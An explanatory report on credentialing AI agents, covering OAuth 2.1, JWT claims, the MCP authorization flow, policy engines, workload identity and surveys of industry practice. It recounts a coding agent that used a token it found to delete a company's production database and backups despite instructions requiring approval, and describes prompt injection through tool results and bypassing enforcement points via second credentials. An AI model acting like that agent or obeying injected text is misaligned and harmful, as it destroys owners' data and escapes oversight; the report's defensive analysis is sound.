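# AI agents as identity principals: credentials, OAuth 2.1 and policy engines

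## Principals, credentials, tokens and policies

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until a task ends. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can invoke, such as a database query, an outgoing email or a payment. South (2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text, an agent acts on external services according to choices the model makes as it runs.

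Before such a service responds, it has to establish who or what is making the request (authentication) and decide whether that party may do what it asks (authorization). The party is a principal, an entity that a system can recognise, grant permissions to and name in its records. Examples include an employee with a company login and a service account, which an organization creates for a program. A principal proves its identity or its right to act with a credential, such as a password, a certificate or an API key (a long secret string that a program sends with each request to another program's interface, or API).

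Non-human principals are not new, and they already outnumber people. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in which the security company Entro counted 144 for every human identity. The open question is whether an agent should be a principal in its own right or work under someone else's name.

### One tool call from instruction to result

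Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026), an article from an identity software vendor, gives the example of an agent that may read a customer's contact details only while it has an active ticket for that customer's account.

1. A person types an instruction. The agent's code adds it to the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and to a description of the available tools, and sends the whole text to the model.
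2. The model outputs text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs: read contact details, for this account. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
3. The agent's code turns that output into a network request, for which it needs a credential. In Auth0's design it obtains an access token, valid for minutes, from an authorization server. That server authenticates the agent, decides which permissions the token will carry, and logs what it issued.
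4. The service that holds the customer records receives the request. It authenticates the caller by checking the token, then allows or refuses this particular lookup. Its log should record the caller, the request and the decision.
5. The contact details come back. The agent's code appends them to the model's input and consults the model again. The loop continues until the model outputs a final answer in place of another tool call.

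Ordinary software makes all the security decisions in steps 3 and 4. It examines the credential and the request but has no information about why the model produced this tool call and not another. For this reason, Otsuka and colleagues write that current mechanisms authenticate the container of an identity but do not examine its content.

Many agents reach their tools through an intermediary, such as a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server typically receives the agent's request and then sends its own request to the service behind it, so authentication has to happen twice. In October 2025, South found that MCP had not fully standardized the second authentication, between the server and the service, and that developers often wrote custom code for it.

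### What a token contains

The parties in steps 3 and 4 have names in OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The resource owner, usually the user, is whoever can grant access. The client is the application that requests it. The authorization server issues the access token, and the resource server holds the data or tool and checks the token. South puts the agent in the client's role, alongside ordinary web and mobile applications.

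Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs. A JWT is a short, digitally signed block of named fields called claims. The authorization server signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a change to the claims. Anyone who obtains an ordinary signed JWT can also read its claims, because the signature does not hide them. Five claims appear throughout the literature on agent identity.

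| Claim | Meaning | What the resource server checks |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The authorization server that issued the token | Whether it trusts this issuer, and whether the signature matches the issuer's key |
| sub (subject) | The principal that the token is about | Whose permissions apply, and which name goes in the log |
| aud (audience) | The service that alone should accept the token | Whether it is that service |
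| exp (expiry) | The time at which the token stops working | Whether that time has passed |
| scope | Named permissions, such as files:read | Whether they cover this request |

The audience check stops a service that receives a token from using it elsewhere. If an agent acts for a user and the token's subject claim names only the user, the resource server's log attributes the agent's actions to the user. Otsuka and colleagues describe a token format that keeps the user in the subject claim and names the agent in a separate "act" (actor) claim, so the resource server can identify both.

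Scopes tend to be coarse. Auth0 contrasts a typical scope, billing:write, with the permission a refund agent might need, which is to issue refunds under 50 dollars. The gap matters because of least privilege, the rule that a principal should hold only the permissions its work requires. An administrator can list those permissions in advance for a program with one fixed job, but nobody knows which ones a flexible agent will need until its task is under way. For that reason, South considers granting permissions in advance to be at odds with least privilege.

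Tokens also differ in how easily a thief can use them. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, including someone who copies it from a log file. A sender-constrained token also requires the sender to prove that it holds a particular private key. With DPoP (Demonstration of Proof-of-Possession), one way to build such a token, the client generates a pair of keys. The authorization server ties the token to the public key, the client signs every request with the private key, and the resource server checks both the token and the signature. Mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates, can serve the same purpose. Otsuka and colleagues think this protection matters more for agents than for people, because agents' tokens tend to stay valid longer and pass through more intermediaries.

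### Rules at the moment of action

A token's scope is fixed when the authorization server issues it, but circumstances can change afterward, and many sensible rules depend on details that a scope cannot express. A policy engine is software that fills this gap. It decides whether a request is allowed by evaluating written rules, often in a dedicated language such as Rego or Cedar. The enforcement point is the component that intercepts the request and carries out the engine's decision.

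Auth0 publishes a small example of such a rule, in which an agent may read an account if it has an unexpired assignment to that account. The engine checks the expiry against the current time when the agent attempts the read, so an expired assignment blocks the request even if nobody has edited the agent's permissions.

The location of an enforcement point matters as much as the rule it applies. Otsuka and colleagues describe enforcement points at the boundary of each tool, where they can stop a prohibited action before it reaches the service. An audit log only helps people find the action later. But an enforcement point covers only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent that finds a second credential and a second route to the same database can bypass the check.

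### Why an agent is not an ordinary service account

A service account is safe partly because the code that uses it is fixed. Auth0 uses this point to explain why organizations have got away with giving such accounts broad permissions, since an auditor can read the program and see that it only runs the nightly backup, even if its credential allows more. An agent's next action depends on text that no auditor can read in advance, and the same input may lead to different actions on different runs.

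Auth0 recounts an incident in which an agent did serious damage without any attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, found a token, and used it to send a single request that deleted the company's production database and every volume-level backup in nine seconds. The system prompt had told the agent to do nothing destructive without approval, but a system prompt is only text in the model's input, and nothing enforces it. The token carried the necessary permissions, so checking the token alone gave no reason to refuse the request.

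Attackers can exploit the same property through prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input causes it to follow someone else's instructions. Such text can enter at step 5 of the lookup above, where whatever a tool returns, whether an email, a web page or a customer's ticket, goes into the same input as the user's instruction. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the agent's credentials stay valid throughout. Every cryptographic check passes, even though the agent is now working for the attacker. A sender-constrained token does not help, because the attacker doesn't need to steal it. The hijacked agent still holds the private key and signs the requests itself.

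Attackers have long exploited ordinary programs through hostile input, but this usually depends on a defect in the code, and repairing it returns the program to its fixed set of actions. For an agent, reading text and acting on it is normal operation. Auth0 concludes that the credential's scope becomes one of the few constraints left. The company sells tools for narrowing credentials and has an interest in that conclusion, but South's white paper for a standards body also says that flexible, non-deterministic behaviour sets agents apart from other software.

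### Four things "agent identity" can mean

People who discuss an agent's identity often mean different things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four, and argue that confusing them leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

The model is the trained artifact, which consists of its weights (the numbers that training produced), its architecture and the record of its training. It stays the same until someone retrains it. Developers often disclose details about the model in a model card, but the card offers no cryptographic proof that a given deployment runs that model.

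The configured agent is a model plus a system prompt, persona, tools and credentials. Operators can change all of these, and attackers can interfere with several of them without touching the model. Otsuka and colleagues judge that most identity-related vulnerabilities arise at this level.

A workload is running software, such as a process, a container or a service instance. Its identity specifies which instance is on the network now, on which host and under which cloud account. One configured agent may run as thousands of workloads at once, each with its own short-lived certificate or signed token. This credential can prove that a trusted process sent a request, but it doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

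Finally, a delegated grant is an authorization that derives from a person or an organization and usually takes the form of an OAuth token. It describes what its holder may do and for whom. Because a model, a configured agent or a workload can each carry such a grant, Otsuka and colleagues do not treat it as a fourth category alongside those three.

Two copies of one model can be different principals. A company could use identical weights for two jobs that Auth0 mentions, summarizing support tickets and issuing refunds. If each job has its own account, the billing service can allow one to issue refunds and refuse the other, and its log will name them separately. If both use one API key, the billing service treats them as a single principal with the permissions of both. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an operator can run hundreds of instances that all present the same credential. Whether two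 pieces of software count as one principal or two depends on how the surrounding systems register them, not on their weights.

### How organizations credential their agents

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identity principals and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Both figures come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* says that the research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain for the company in December 2025. All were technology executives or platform managers at banks and at enterprises with at least 250 employees. The 21.9% may come from a somewhat different sample. The 45.6% appears to concern how agents authenticate to one another,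 so the two percentages probably have different denominators.

Newer surveys found more organizations with individual agent identities, though their figures vary widely. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey of 202 enterprise IT and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates ran for the security company Cequence. In that survey, 54.5% of organizations required unique identities for agents and enforced the requirement, 32.2% had the requirement but did not enforce it consistently, and 3% acknowledged that agents shared or inherited credentials.

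The largest and most recent survey found more mixed results. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports that Postman, which makes tools for API developers, questioned nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. About a third gave every agent its own identity. At three in ten, agents used ordinary client credentials and so looked like any other program, and about four in ten respondents had not settled how agents should identify themselves. Only a quarter of the organizations had agents calling their APIs in production, so many of the undecided may not have needed to decide yet. However, sharing credentials was more common among companies that design their APIs before the software around them, even though these companies ran more agents and were more likely to keep an inventory of them. Of these companies, 43.2% let agents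 use ordinary shared credentials, against 23.0% of other companies.

Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cover how agents authenticate in practice. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) draws on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. The identity vendor Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the organizations surveyed, 52% used workload identities for agents, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% used the identities of human users. These percentages add up to more than 100, so many organizations must use several methods. The other survey, commissioned by the identity vendor Strata and released in February 2026, found that 44% used static API keys, 43% used usernames and passwords, and 35% used shared service accounts.

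Every one of these surveys had a sponsor that could gain sales from worrying results. The surveys also differed in their questions and respondents, and a security leader who describes company policy will give a rosier answer than a developer who knows which key the agent uses. Depending on the survey, between about a fifth and a little over half of organizations give agents identities of their own. The 3% in the Cequence survey looks like an outlier beside the much higher rates of sharing elsewhere. An agent on a shared key is not a separate principal, so the organization cannot restrict or cut off that agent alone. If the agent starts trying to access data it should not have, the organization must disable every program that uses the key.

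There are four views on what should replace these arrangements. The first is that an agent is a user's delegate and should act under OAuth 2.1, a stricter revision of the OAuth standard, with a token the user has approved. The second is that an agent is a workload and should prove its identity with its own credentials. The third is that software called a policy engine should check every action against written rules, whatever credential the agent presents. The fourth is that permission should be attached to the task and end when the task does.

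Across these views, security specialists disagree about whether the permissions that agents accumulate make them priority targets for attackers. There is also disagreement about whether policy checks stop harmful actions in practice, and about who is able to write the rules. It remains uncertain whether anyone can reliably trace an agent's action to a responsible person.

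## The view that an agent acts for a user through OAuth 2.1

When an agent fetches a document for someone, the right to read it belongs to that person. On the delegation view, the agent should borrow a limited part of that right for a limited time and have no authority of its own. OAuth already works this way for ordinary applications. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) gives the example of a financial management service that needs a customer's bank transactions. The customer logs in at the bank, and the bank issues the service a token for the transaction history.

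Before OAuth, the customer would have given the service a password. Hardt and colleagues list the consequences. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form, and can do far more with the account than its job requires. The customer can revoke its access only by changing the password, which also revokes every other application's access. A break-in at any one application exposes all the data the password protects. With an agent, a successful prompt injection would also give an attacker all of that access.

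### The argument for delegation

South maintains that an agent is an OAuth client like any other. If so, companies can secure it with established practices and with the login systems and authorization servers they already run. Tabata (2026) similarly writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the latest MCP rules apply established OAuth practice and add no fundamentally new concepts. South also warns that if every vendor builds its own identity system for agents, developers will have to write a separate integration for each one, and each system will have its own weaknesses.

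Agents now often impersonate their users, so a service cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's own. South wants to replace this with explicit delegation, in which tokens identify both the user and the agent, for example through the actor claim. With such a token, a file store could let a person delete files but refuse the same request from that person's agent. It could also cut off the agent without locking out the user. MCP's rules do not require an actor claim, so whether an MCP server can make this distinction depends on what the authorization server puts in the token.

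Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, compares the agent to a fiduciary, someone who manages another person's affairs and must follow that person's wishes. Through the token, the owner lends the agent authority and can take it back. If nobody can trace an action to a grant from the owner, Dissanayaka considers that an audit problem.

The people who make this case are less independent of one another than they look. Dissanayaka, an architect at the identity software company WSO2, co-wrote South's white paper. Aaron Parecki of Okta, another identity company, contributed to that paper, co-wrote the OAuth 2.1 draft and proposed the version of MCP authorization that companies can manage centrally. WorkOS, which sells login software, contributed South's working time to the white paper.

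### What OAuth 2.1 consolidates

OAuth 2.0 dates from October 2012. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has since produced separate documents on desktop and mobile applications, browser applications, and security practice. OAuth 2.1 merges these with the original text and drops features that turned out to be insecure.

OAuth 2.1 is still a draft. Version 16, by Hardt and colleagues, is dated 3 September 2026, and the working group aims to submit the text for approval in December 2026. The chapter on browser applications still ends with a note to fill in the rules. MCP refers to version 13, so two products can both support "OAuth 2.1" but follow different versions of the draft.

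The main addition to the usual flow is PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). After a user approves a request, the authorization server sends the user's browser back to the application with a short-lived authorization code, which the application exchanges for a token. An attacker may be able to intercept the code. With PKCE, the application first generates a random secret *v*, the verifier, and sends only its hash, *c* = SHA-256(*v*), with the authorization request. When the application later exchanges the code, it also sends *v*, and the server checks that the hash of *v* equals *c*. Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so an attacker who has both the code and *c* still cannot produce *v*.

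An older option called "plain" used *c* = *v*, which revealed the secret to anyone who saw the first request. Wang and Tschofenig (2026), in *Minutes IETF125*, record a call at the working group's March meeting to remove this option, and version 16 leaves it out.

OAuth 2.1 also omits two older ways of obtaining a token. The implicit grant delivered the token through the browser, where it could leak. In the password grant, the user typed a password into the application. The draft restricts refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. If the client cannot keep its credentials secret, as is usual for desktop software, each refresh token must either work only once or require proof that the client holds a private key.

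A client can also use OAuth 2.1 without a user, by obtaining a token on its own behalf through the client credentials grant. A company can therefore adopt the standard without treating its agents as delegates.

### Fetching one document through MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the specification of 28 July 2026, is the fullest published version of the delegation view for agents. In it, the MCP server is the resource server, the software that connects the agent to that server is the client, and the authorization server may belong to another organization. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) describes the attacks that most of the specification's checks are meant to prevent.

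Dissanayaka works through the flow for a desktop assistant whose user asks for the third-quarter board presentation from the company's file store. The assistant has no token and has never contacted the store.

1. The assistant sends its request without a token. The file store answers with status code 401 (unauthorized) and the address of its resource metadata, a short public description of the server. The answer can also name the scope that the request needs, such as files:read.
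2. The assistant downloads the resource metadata, which lists the authorization servers that the file store trusts. It never has to guess where to get a token, so an attacker has less opportunity to talk it into using the wrong server.
3. The assistant picks an authorization server from the list and downloads that server's own metadata. The issuer named there must be identical to the one whose address the assistant used. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the client must reject metadata from attacker.example that names honest.example as the issuer. This stops a false server from posing as an honest one. The client must also give up at this point if the metadata does not show support for PKCE.
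4. The assistant identifies itself with a client ID. The authorization server associates that ID with a list of return addresses, the places to which it may send the user's browser afterward, and refuses any address that does not match exactly. This prevents open redirection, in which an attacker alters the address so that the user lands on a phishing site.
5. The assistant creates a PKCE verifier and puts its hash in the authorization request. An attacker who intercepts the code cannot redeem it. A stolen code that an attacker plants in a different session also fails, because it belongs to a different verifier.
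6. The same request contains a resource parameter, which gives the address of the file store. The authorization server uses it to set the token's audience. The parameter prevents nothing by itself, but the check in step 10 depends on it.
7. The assistant opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The user logs in there, sees the name of the application and approves or refuses. Approval also protects against confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker exploits the permissions of a trusted intermediary. Some MCP servers use one fixed client ID at another company's service on behalf of all their own clients. They must get the user's consent for each newly registered client, or an attacker's client could benefit from an approval that the user gave to a different one.
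8. The browser returns to the assistant with an authorization code and usually the name of the issuer. The assistant compares that name, character by character, with the one it recorded in step 3. This prevents a mix-up attack, in which someone who controls one authorization server gets the client to send it a code from an honest server.
9. The assistant sends the code, the verifier and the resource parameter to the authorization server. The server checks the verifier against the hash and issues an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.
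10. The assistant repeats its original request with the token attached. The file store carries out the audience check, so a malicious server cannot reuse there a token that a client had sent it.

Dissanayaka considers missing audience checks the weakness that attackers exploit most often in MCP deployments. WorkOS (2026) wrote in September that many developers still omit both the resource parameter and the audience check, although MCP has required the parameter since June 2025. Both claims are practitioners' judgments, not measurements.

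An MCP server also must not forward the assistant's token to a service behind it. If the file store keeps its documents with a separate storage provider, it has to act as an OAuth client itself and obtain another token for that provider. Otherwise, every server in a chain could reuse a credential that it received only for its own use.

The issuer check in step 8 has a gap because the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to validate the issuer's name but only encourages authorization servers to send it, as Lauber (2026) proposed in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*. A client must reject a response without the name if the server has announced that it sends one. Without that announcement, the client accepts the response and goes ahead unprotected. A later revision will probably make the name mandatory, but that may not be enough, since Wang and Tschofenig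 record an objection from Kaixuan Luo that the issuer's name in the response is not a sufficient defence on its own.

The ten steps protect the code and the token from outsiders but do little against prompt injection, since a hijacked assistant can complete all of them correctly. Dissanayaka acknowledges that OAuth can establish whether a grant is valid, but not whether the agent should have used it.

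### Optional rules and uncertain adoption

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol specification, so MCP servers do not have to follow these rules. Servers that support authorization and communicate over the web should follow them. A server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text directly with the client should not. It takes its credentials, which can include a fixed API key, from its environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program.

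Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times the number at the start of the year. Download counts include repeated and automated installations, and they do not show how many servers require OAuth or how many perform the audience check. Strata's figure for static API keys does not show this either, because it covers agents in general.

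### Asking for more permission

An agent often discovers partway through a task that it needs a permission it did not request. The Model Context Protocol specification handles this with step-up authorization.

In its example, the server's first 401 response names files:read, so the client requests that scope and receives a token for it. Later the client tries to change a file. The server answers with status code 403 (forbidden), reports an insufficient scope and names files:write. The client then combines the scopes it requested before with those in the new response:

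{files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}

The client goes through authorization again with both scopes and retries the change with the new token. If the request still fails after a few attempts, the client treats the failure as permanent.

The client requests the union of its older scopes and the new ones because the server's response may list only the scopes the current operation needs. A client that requested files:write alone could end up with a token that no longer lets it read. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification recommended that servers repeat the older scopes in their response. The July 2026 version makes the client responsible for tracking them.

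The specification defines the union using the scopes the client previously requested, which may include some the user refused. Read literally, this rule would have the client request a refused permission again at the next step-up. The procedure also has no step for giving up scopes the client no longer needs, so permissions can accumulate over a long task.

The client's first request can also be too broad. If the 401 response names no scope, the client asks for every scope in the server's published list. According to the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification, this is because general-purpose clients usually don't know enough to choose among a particular server's permissions. The list is supposed to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use. If an operator lists everything the server can do, the client will request all of it on the first consent screen.

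Dissanayaka describes step-up as "still human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller." Each step-up leaves a record and lets the authorization server prompt the user for approval. But the user sees a request for a scope, such as permission to write files, and has to judge whether the task needs it.

### How MCP changed the way clients register

MCP's first version, from November 2024, had no authentication. Its developers adopted OAuth 2.1 in 2025, initially with default addresses for login, token and registration requests. According to Descope, a vendor of login software, the June 2025 revision removed these defaults and made resource metadata mandatory. This separated the roles of MCP server and authorization server more clearly. A company can now point all its MCP servers to the authorization server it already runs, as South recommends, so the developer of each MCP server does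 not have to build a login system.

In ordinary OAuth, an application's developer registers it in advance with each service it will use. This is harder with MCP because users can connect their client to any server by entering its address, so the client's developer cannot know all the authorization servers in advance.

MCP's early solution was Dynamic Client Registration. A client sends its name and return addresses to a public registration endpoint and receives a client ID. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes several problems with this approach. Each installation usually gets its own ID, so a person who uses Claude Desktop on a Windows computer and a Mac creates two registrations. An administrator may find thousands of records for a single application. Anyone can flood the endpoint with registrations, and the server has no safe way to tell a client that its ID has expired.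 South objects most to the anonymity, since nothing connects such a client to an accountable developer or organization.

The November 2025 revision introduced Client ID Metadata Documents as the preferred registration method when the client and authorization server have no earlier relationship. The client ID is a web address that the developer controls. The authorization server downloads a short document from that address containing the application's name and permitted return addresses. The ID in the document must match the address exactly. All copies of an application can share one ID, which does not expire. The server also no longer needs a public endpoint that lets strangers write to its database.

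Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists Dynamic Client Registration as deprecated from July 2026, with at least twelve months before removal. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets the order of preference. A client first uses any ID it already has with the authorization server. If it has none, it tries a metadata document, then Dynamic Client Registration, and finally asks the user to enter the details. The standard for metadata documents, which replace Dynamic Client Registration, is still a draft. Parecki and Smith (2026) published version 02 of it, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, in July 2026, but MCP still refers to version 00.

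A metadata document shows who controls a web address, but it does not prove that the program making the request is the one described there. The sample document in Model Context Protocol's registration rules has redirect addresses on the user's computer and no secret for the client to present. A malicious program on that computer could use the same client ID, and the user would see a familiar name on the consent screen.

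The Model Context Protocol blog post rates this attack as moderately difficult because the attacker must first get the user to run the program. It proposes that the developer's servers sign a short-lived statement for each genuine client. The defence would be stronger if the operating system confirmed that the software is legitimate, but the post leaves that for future work. In the meantime, the Model Context Protocol security rules advise authorization servers to display an extra warning when an application's only return addresses are on the user's machine.

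### When the employer approves instead of the user

Asking each user for approval is awkward in a company. According to a June 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, every employee has to authorize every server separately, and security teams cannot enforce a consistent policy or consult a central record of access. Employees can also connect a personal account to a work tool. Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, proposed moving these decisions to the company's identity provider, the system that manages employee logins. The resulting extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, became stable in June 2026.

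It relies on a signed statement called the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). An employee logs in to the agent application through the company's identity provider, and the application asks the provider for an ID-JAG for a particular MCP server. The provider checks the company's policy, which can depend on the employee's groups and role, and either issues the ID-JAG or refuses. If the provider issues it, the application sends it to the MCP server's authorization server, which validates it and returns an access token.

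Anthropic's documentation describes that last exchange as a single direct request, with no browser redirect or consent page. The service at the other end keeps some control. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, checks the company's statement and then issues its own tokens with its own scopes. The MCP server receives an ordinary token, so the audience check applies as before.

Okta was the extension's only identity provider at launch. The Model Context Protocol post lists Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code as clients, and seven companies whose servers support it, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear. Atlassian described its support as a private beta. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page still lists the ID-JAG standard as a working draft, at version 04 from May 2026.

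Under central approval, the agent still acts under a particular employee's identity, but the employer decides which tools it may reach, and the employee may never see a screen that names the agent. This makes sense for company data, which the employee does not own. It fits less well with Dissanayaka's account, in which everything the agent does rests on a person's consent. Central approval also makes mistakes more serious, because an administrator who enables the wrong server enables it for a whole group of employees.

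### Where OAuth falls short

In October 2025, South judged that OAuth 2.1 worked well for an agent that uses several tools within one organization while its user is present. A typical case is an assistant that looks up a customer, updates a project tracker and searches internal documents. All three tools accept logins from the same provider, and one team of administrators sets the permissions. South saw gaps in OAuth 2.1 when agents work long after the user has left, deal with other organizations or serve several people at once.

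Newer rules support long tasks better. Tabata notes that MCP's July 2026 revision explains how clients can request refresh tokens and keep earlier scopes during a step-up, which helps an agent continue for hours or days. For decisions that need a person, South recommends Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an existing standard that sends the agent's request to the user's phone or another trusted device. The agent can do other work until the user answers. The request can include a message about the proposed action, which helps a user who gave the original instruction hours earlier.

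These mechanisms keep a grant usable for longer, but they do not show whether the user still wants what the agent is doing. Dissanayaka observes that OAuth records consent once, when the user makes the grant, and that the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never imagined. This is partly because the authorization server evaluates policy only when it creates a token. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the resource server then only has to validate the token. For an application with a few predictable functions, this saves work with little downside. But an agent can make many different decisions before its token expires, and the policy behind the token may not have been written for any of them.

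Using an agent across organizations remains difficult. An ID-JAG helps if the outside service accepts statements from the company's identity provider. South describes a harder case, in which an agent finds a new server in a public catalogue during a task. The server has no reason to trust the agent, and the user has no reason to trust the server. The case is harder still if the agent passes part of the task to another agent.

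An agent that works for a team can also reveal one member's data to another. For example, if one member's grant lets an agent in a shared chat channel read a confidential budget, the agent may disclose figures to another member who asks about the budget but has no right to see it. South recommends that an agent's permissions match those of the people who will receive its output, but found no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

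Some agents bypass OAuth. A browser agent works in a session where the user has already logged in, so it never requests a token, and its actions appear to the website as the user's own. Delegation was meant to replace this kind of impersonation. South mentions Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal under which an agent platform signs its web requests. The signature would let a website identify the platform but would not limit what the agent may do in the user's account.

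Even when OAuth works as intended, it gives a service less information about the agent than about its user. A client ID from a metadata document identifies an application and is the same for every copy of it. Dissanayaka stresses that the ID does not authenticate a particular agent instance, and South considers it insufficient to identify a workload or an agent. If one copy of an assistant starts deleting files, the authorization server can revoke that user's grant, but the client ID alone will not show which machine the copy was running on or whether someone had altered its code.

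## The view that an agent is a workload with its own credentials

Companies had to identify individual running programs before they had agents, because a large online service may consist of hundreds of programs that call one another with no user present. Many use workload identity, in which the platform that runs a program checks the program and its machine, then gives the program a name and a short-lived credential. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents.

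On this view, an agent is a workload with one unusual component, the language model, so tools, other services and the model provider should authenticate it as they would any other program.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues began as an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and was still one at version 03 in July 2026. By September the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. The adopted text is the group's starting point and has not been approved as a standard.

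### The case for reusing existing standards

According to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Pieter Kasselman argued to the group in June that AI is software, and that people who feel everything about it is new tend to invent protocols they do not need. Lombardo recalls in *Assembly Required* that each IETF group was looking at agents from its own perspective, and that new proposals kept starting from first principles even though OAuth and workload identity were already in use on a very large scale.

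The draft therefore arranges existing protocols, without defining new ones, into a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which one product or several could implement. The model is a stack in which each layer relies on those below it. From bottom to top, the layers are the agent's identifier, credentials, provisioning (how the agent obtains and renews its credentials), authentication, authorization and monitoring. Policy and compliance run alongside the whole stack.

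AIMS uses OAuth for authorization, so it is compatible with the delegation view. Even when a user has approved the access, an AIMS agent proves its identity to the authorization server with its workload credential, rather than the fixed secret that ordinary OAuth clients often use. The token names the agent as the client and the user, if there is one, as the subject. Aaron Parecki, who co-wrote OAuth 2.1, became a co-author of the draft between the March and July versions. Most of the other co-authors work for companies that sell identity or security products, and one works for OpenAI.

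Yaron Sheffer, a member of the working group, supported the project but told the June meeting that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". In a written review, which Bu (2026) quotes in a reply on the group's mailing list, he asked when a workload credential is enough without OAuth. If one program calls another inside the same company and no user is involved, the receiving service can read the caller's verified identifier and decide on its own whether to allow the call. That takes one round trip and no authorization server. Sheffer proposed treating this as the baseline and adding OAuth only where a request must carry a user's delegated authority. Version 03 does not make this distinction, so developers still have to work out which calls need OAuth as well as a workload credential.

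### One name and a key to prove it

Every agent in AIMS must have exactly one WIMSE identifier. Permissions and logs refer to this identifier, so it must stay the same for as long as the workload identity exists. The most widely used kind comes from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming and credentialing workloads. A SPIFFE identifier has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`. The trust domain is the organization or system whose issuing authority certifies the name, and the path specifies the workload. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a format in which the trust domain belongs to the customer's organization and the path identifies the resource that hosts the agent.

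Several running copies of an agent may share one identifier. The WIMSE architecture draft, which the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* summarizes, defines a workload as software executing for a specific purpose, potentially with several running instances. If an operator gives 500 copies of an assistant the same identifier, a log that records only identifiers will not show which copy deleted a file. Workload identity can distinguish copies that share a client ID, but only if the operator gives each copy its own identifier or also logs which certificate each copy used.

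An identifier alone proves nothing, because any program can send one. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential is usually an X.509 certificate, the format websites use. It contains the identifier, a public key, an expiry time and the issuing authority's signature, while the agent keeps the matching private key. Gilman's *Quick intro to SPIFFE* specifies that a SPIFFE certificate carries exactly one identifier, so a service never has to choose between two.

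WIMSE also defines a Workload Identity Token (WIT), a JWT that ties an identifier to a public key in the same way. Using a certificate or a WIT requires the private key, so someone who obtains only the certificate or token cannot use it. SPIFFE also has the JWT-SVID, a short-lived bearer credential that anyone who obtains it can use until it expires. Knowing that a product supports SPIFFE is therefore not enough to tell whether a thief could use its credentials.

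### Checks before the credential is issued

A newly started program has no credential it can use to request its first one. SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, solves this by examining the program from outside. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE's checks.

1. An administrator registers an identifier together with the properties that its workload must have.
2. The agent starts and requests a credential from a SPIRE process on the same machine.
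3. SPIRE inspects the requesting program. It can check the operating system account, the service account on the platform that runs the container, the hash of the container image (the packaged software), and the cloud provider's description of the machine.
4. If the properties match, SPIRE issues a credential for the registered identifier. A rogue program on the same machine fails the check, so it cannot obtain another program's credential just by asking.
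5. SPIRE replaces the credential before it expires.

In their March version, Kasselman and colleagues compared such checks to the identity proofing a person goes through when opening an account. The July version calls them posture assessment and makes them part of provisioning. The results can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier the credential contains and how long it lasts. The evidence can include measurements from secure hardware, records of where the software came from, its configuration, and a statement from an operator.

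The draft does not require any particular check, which makes it easy to adopt, but the credential is only as trustworthy as the evidence behind it. A service cannot distinguish a certificate based on hardware measurements from one based on an operator's assertion unless the issuer includes that information or the service already has the issuer's rules.

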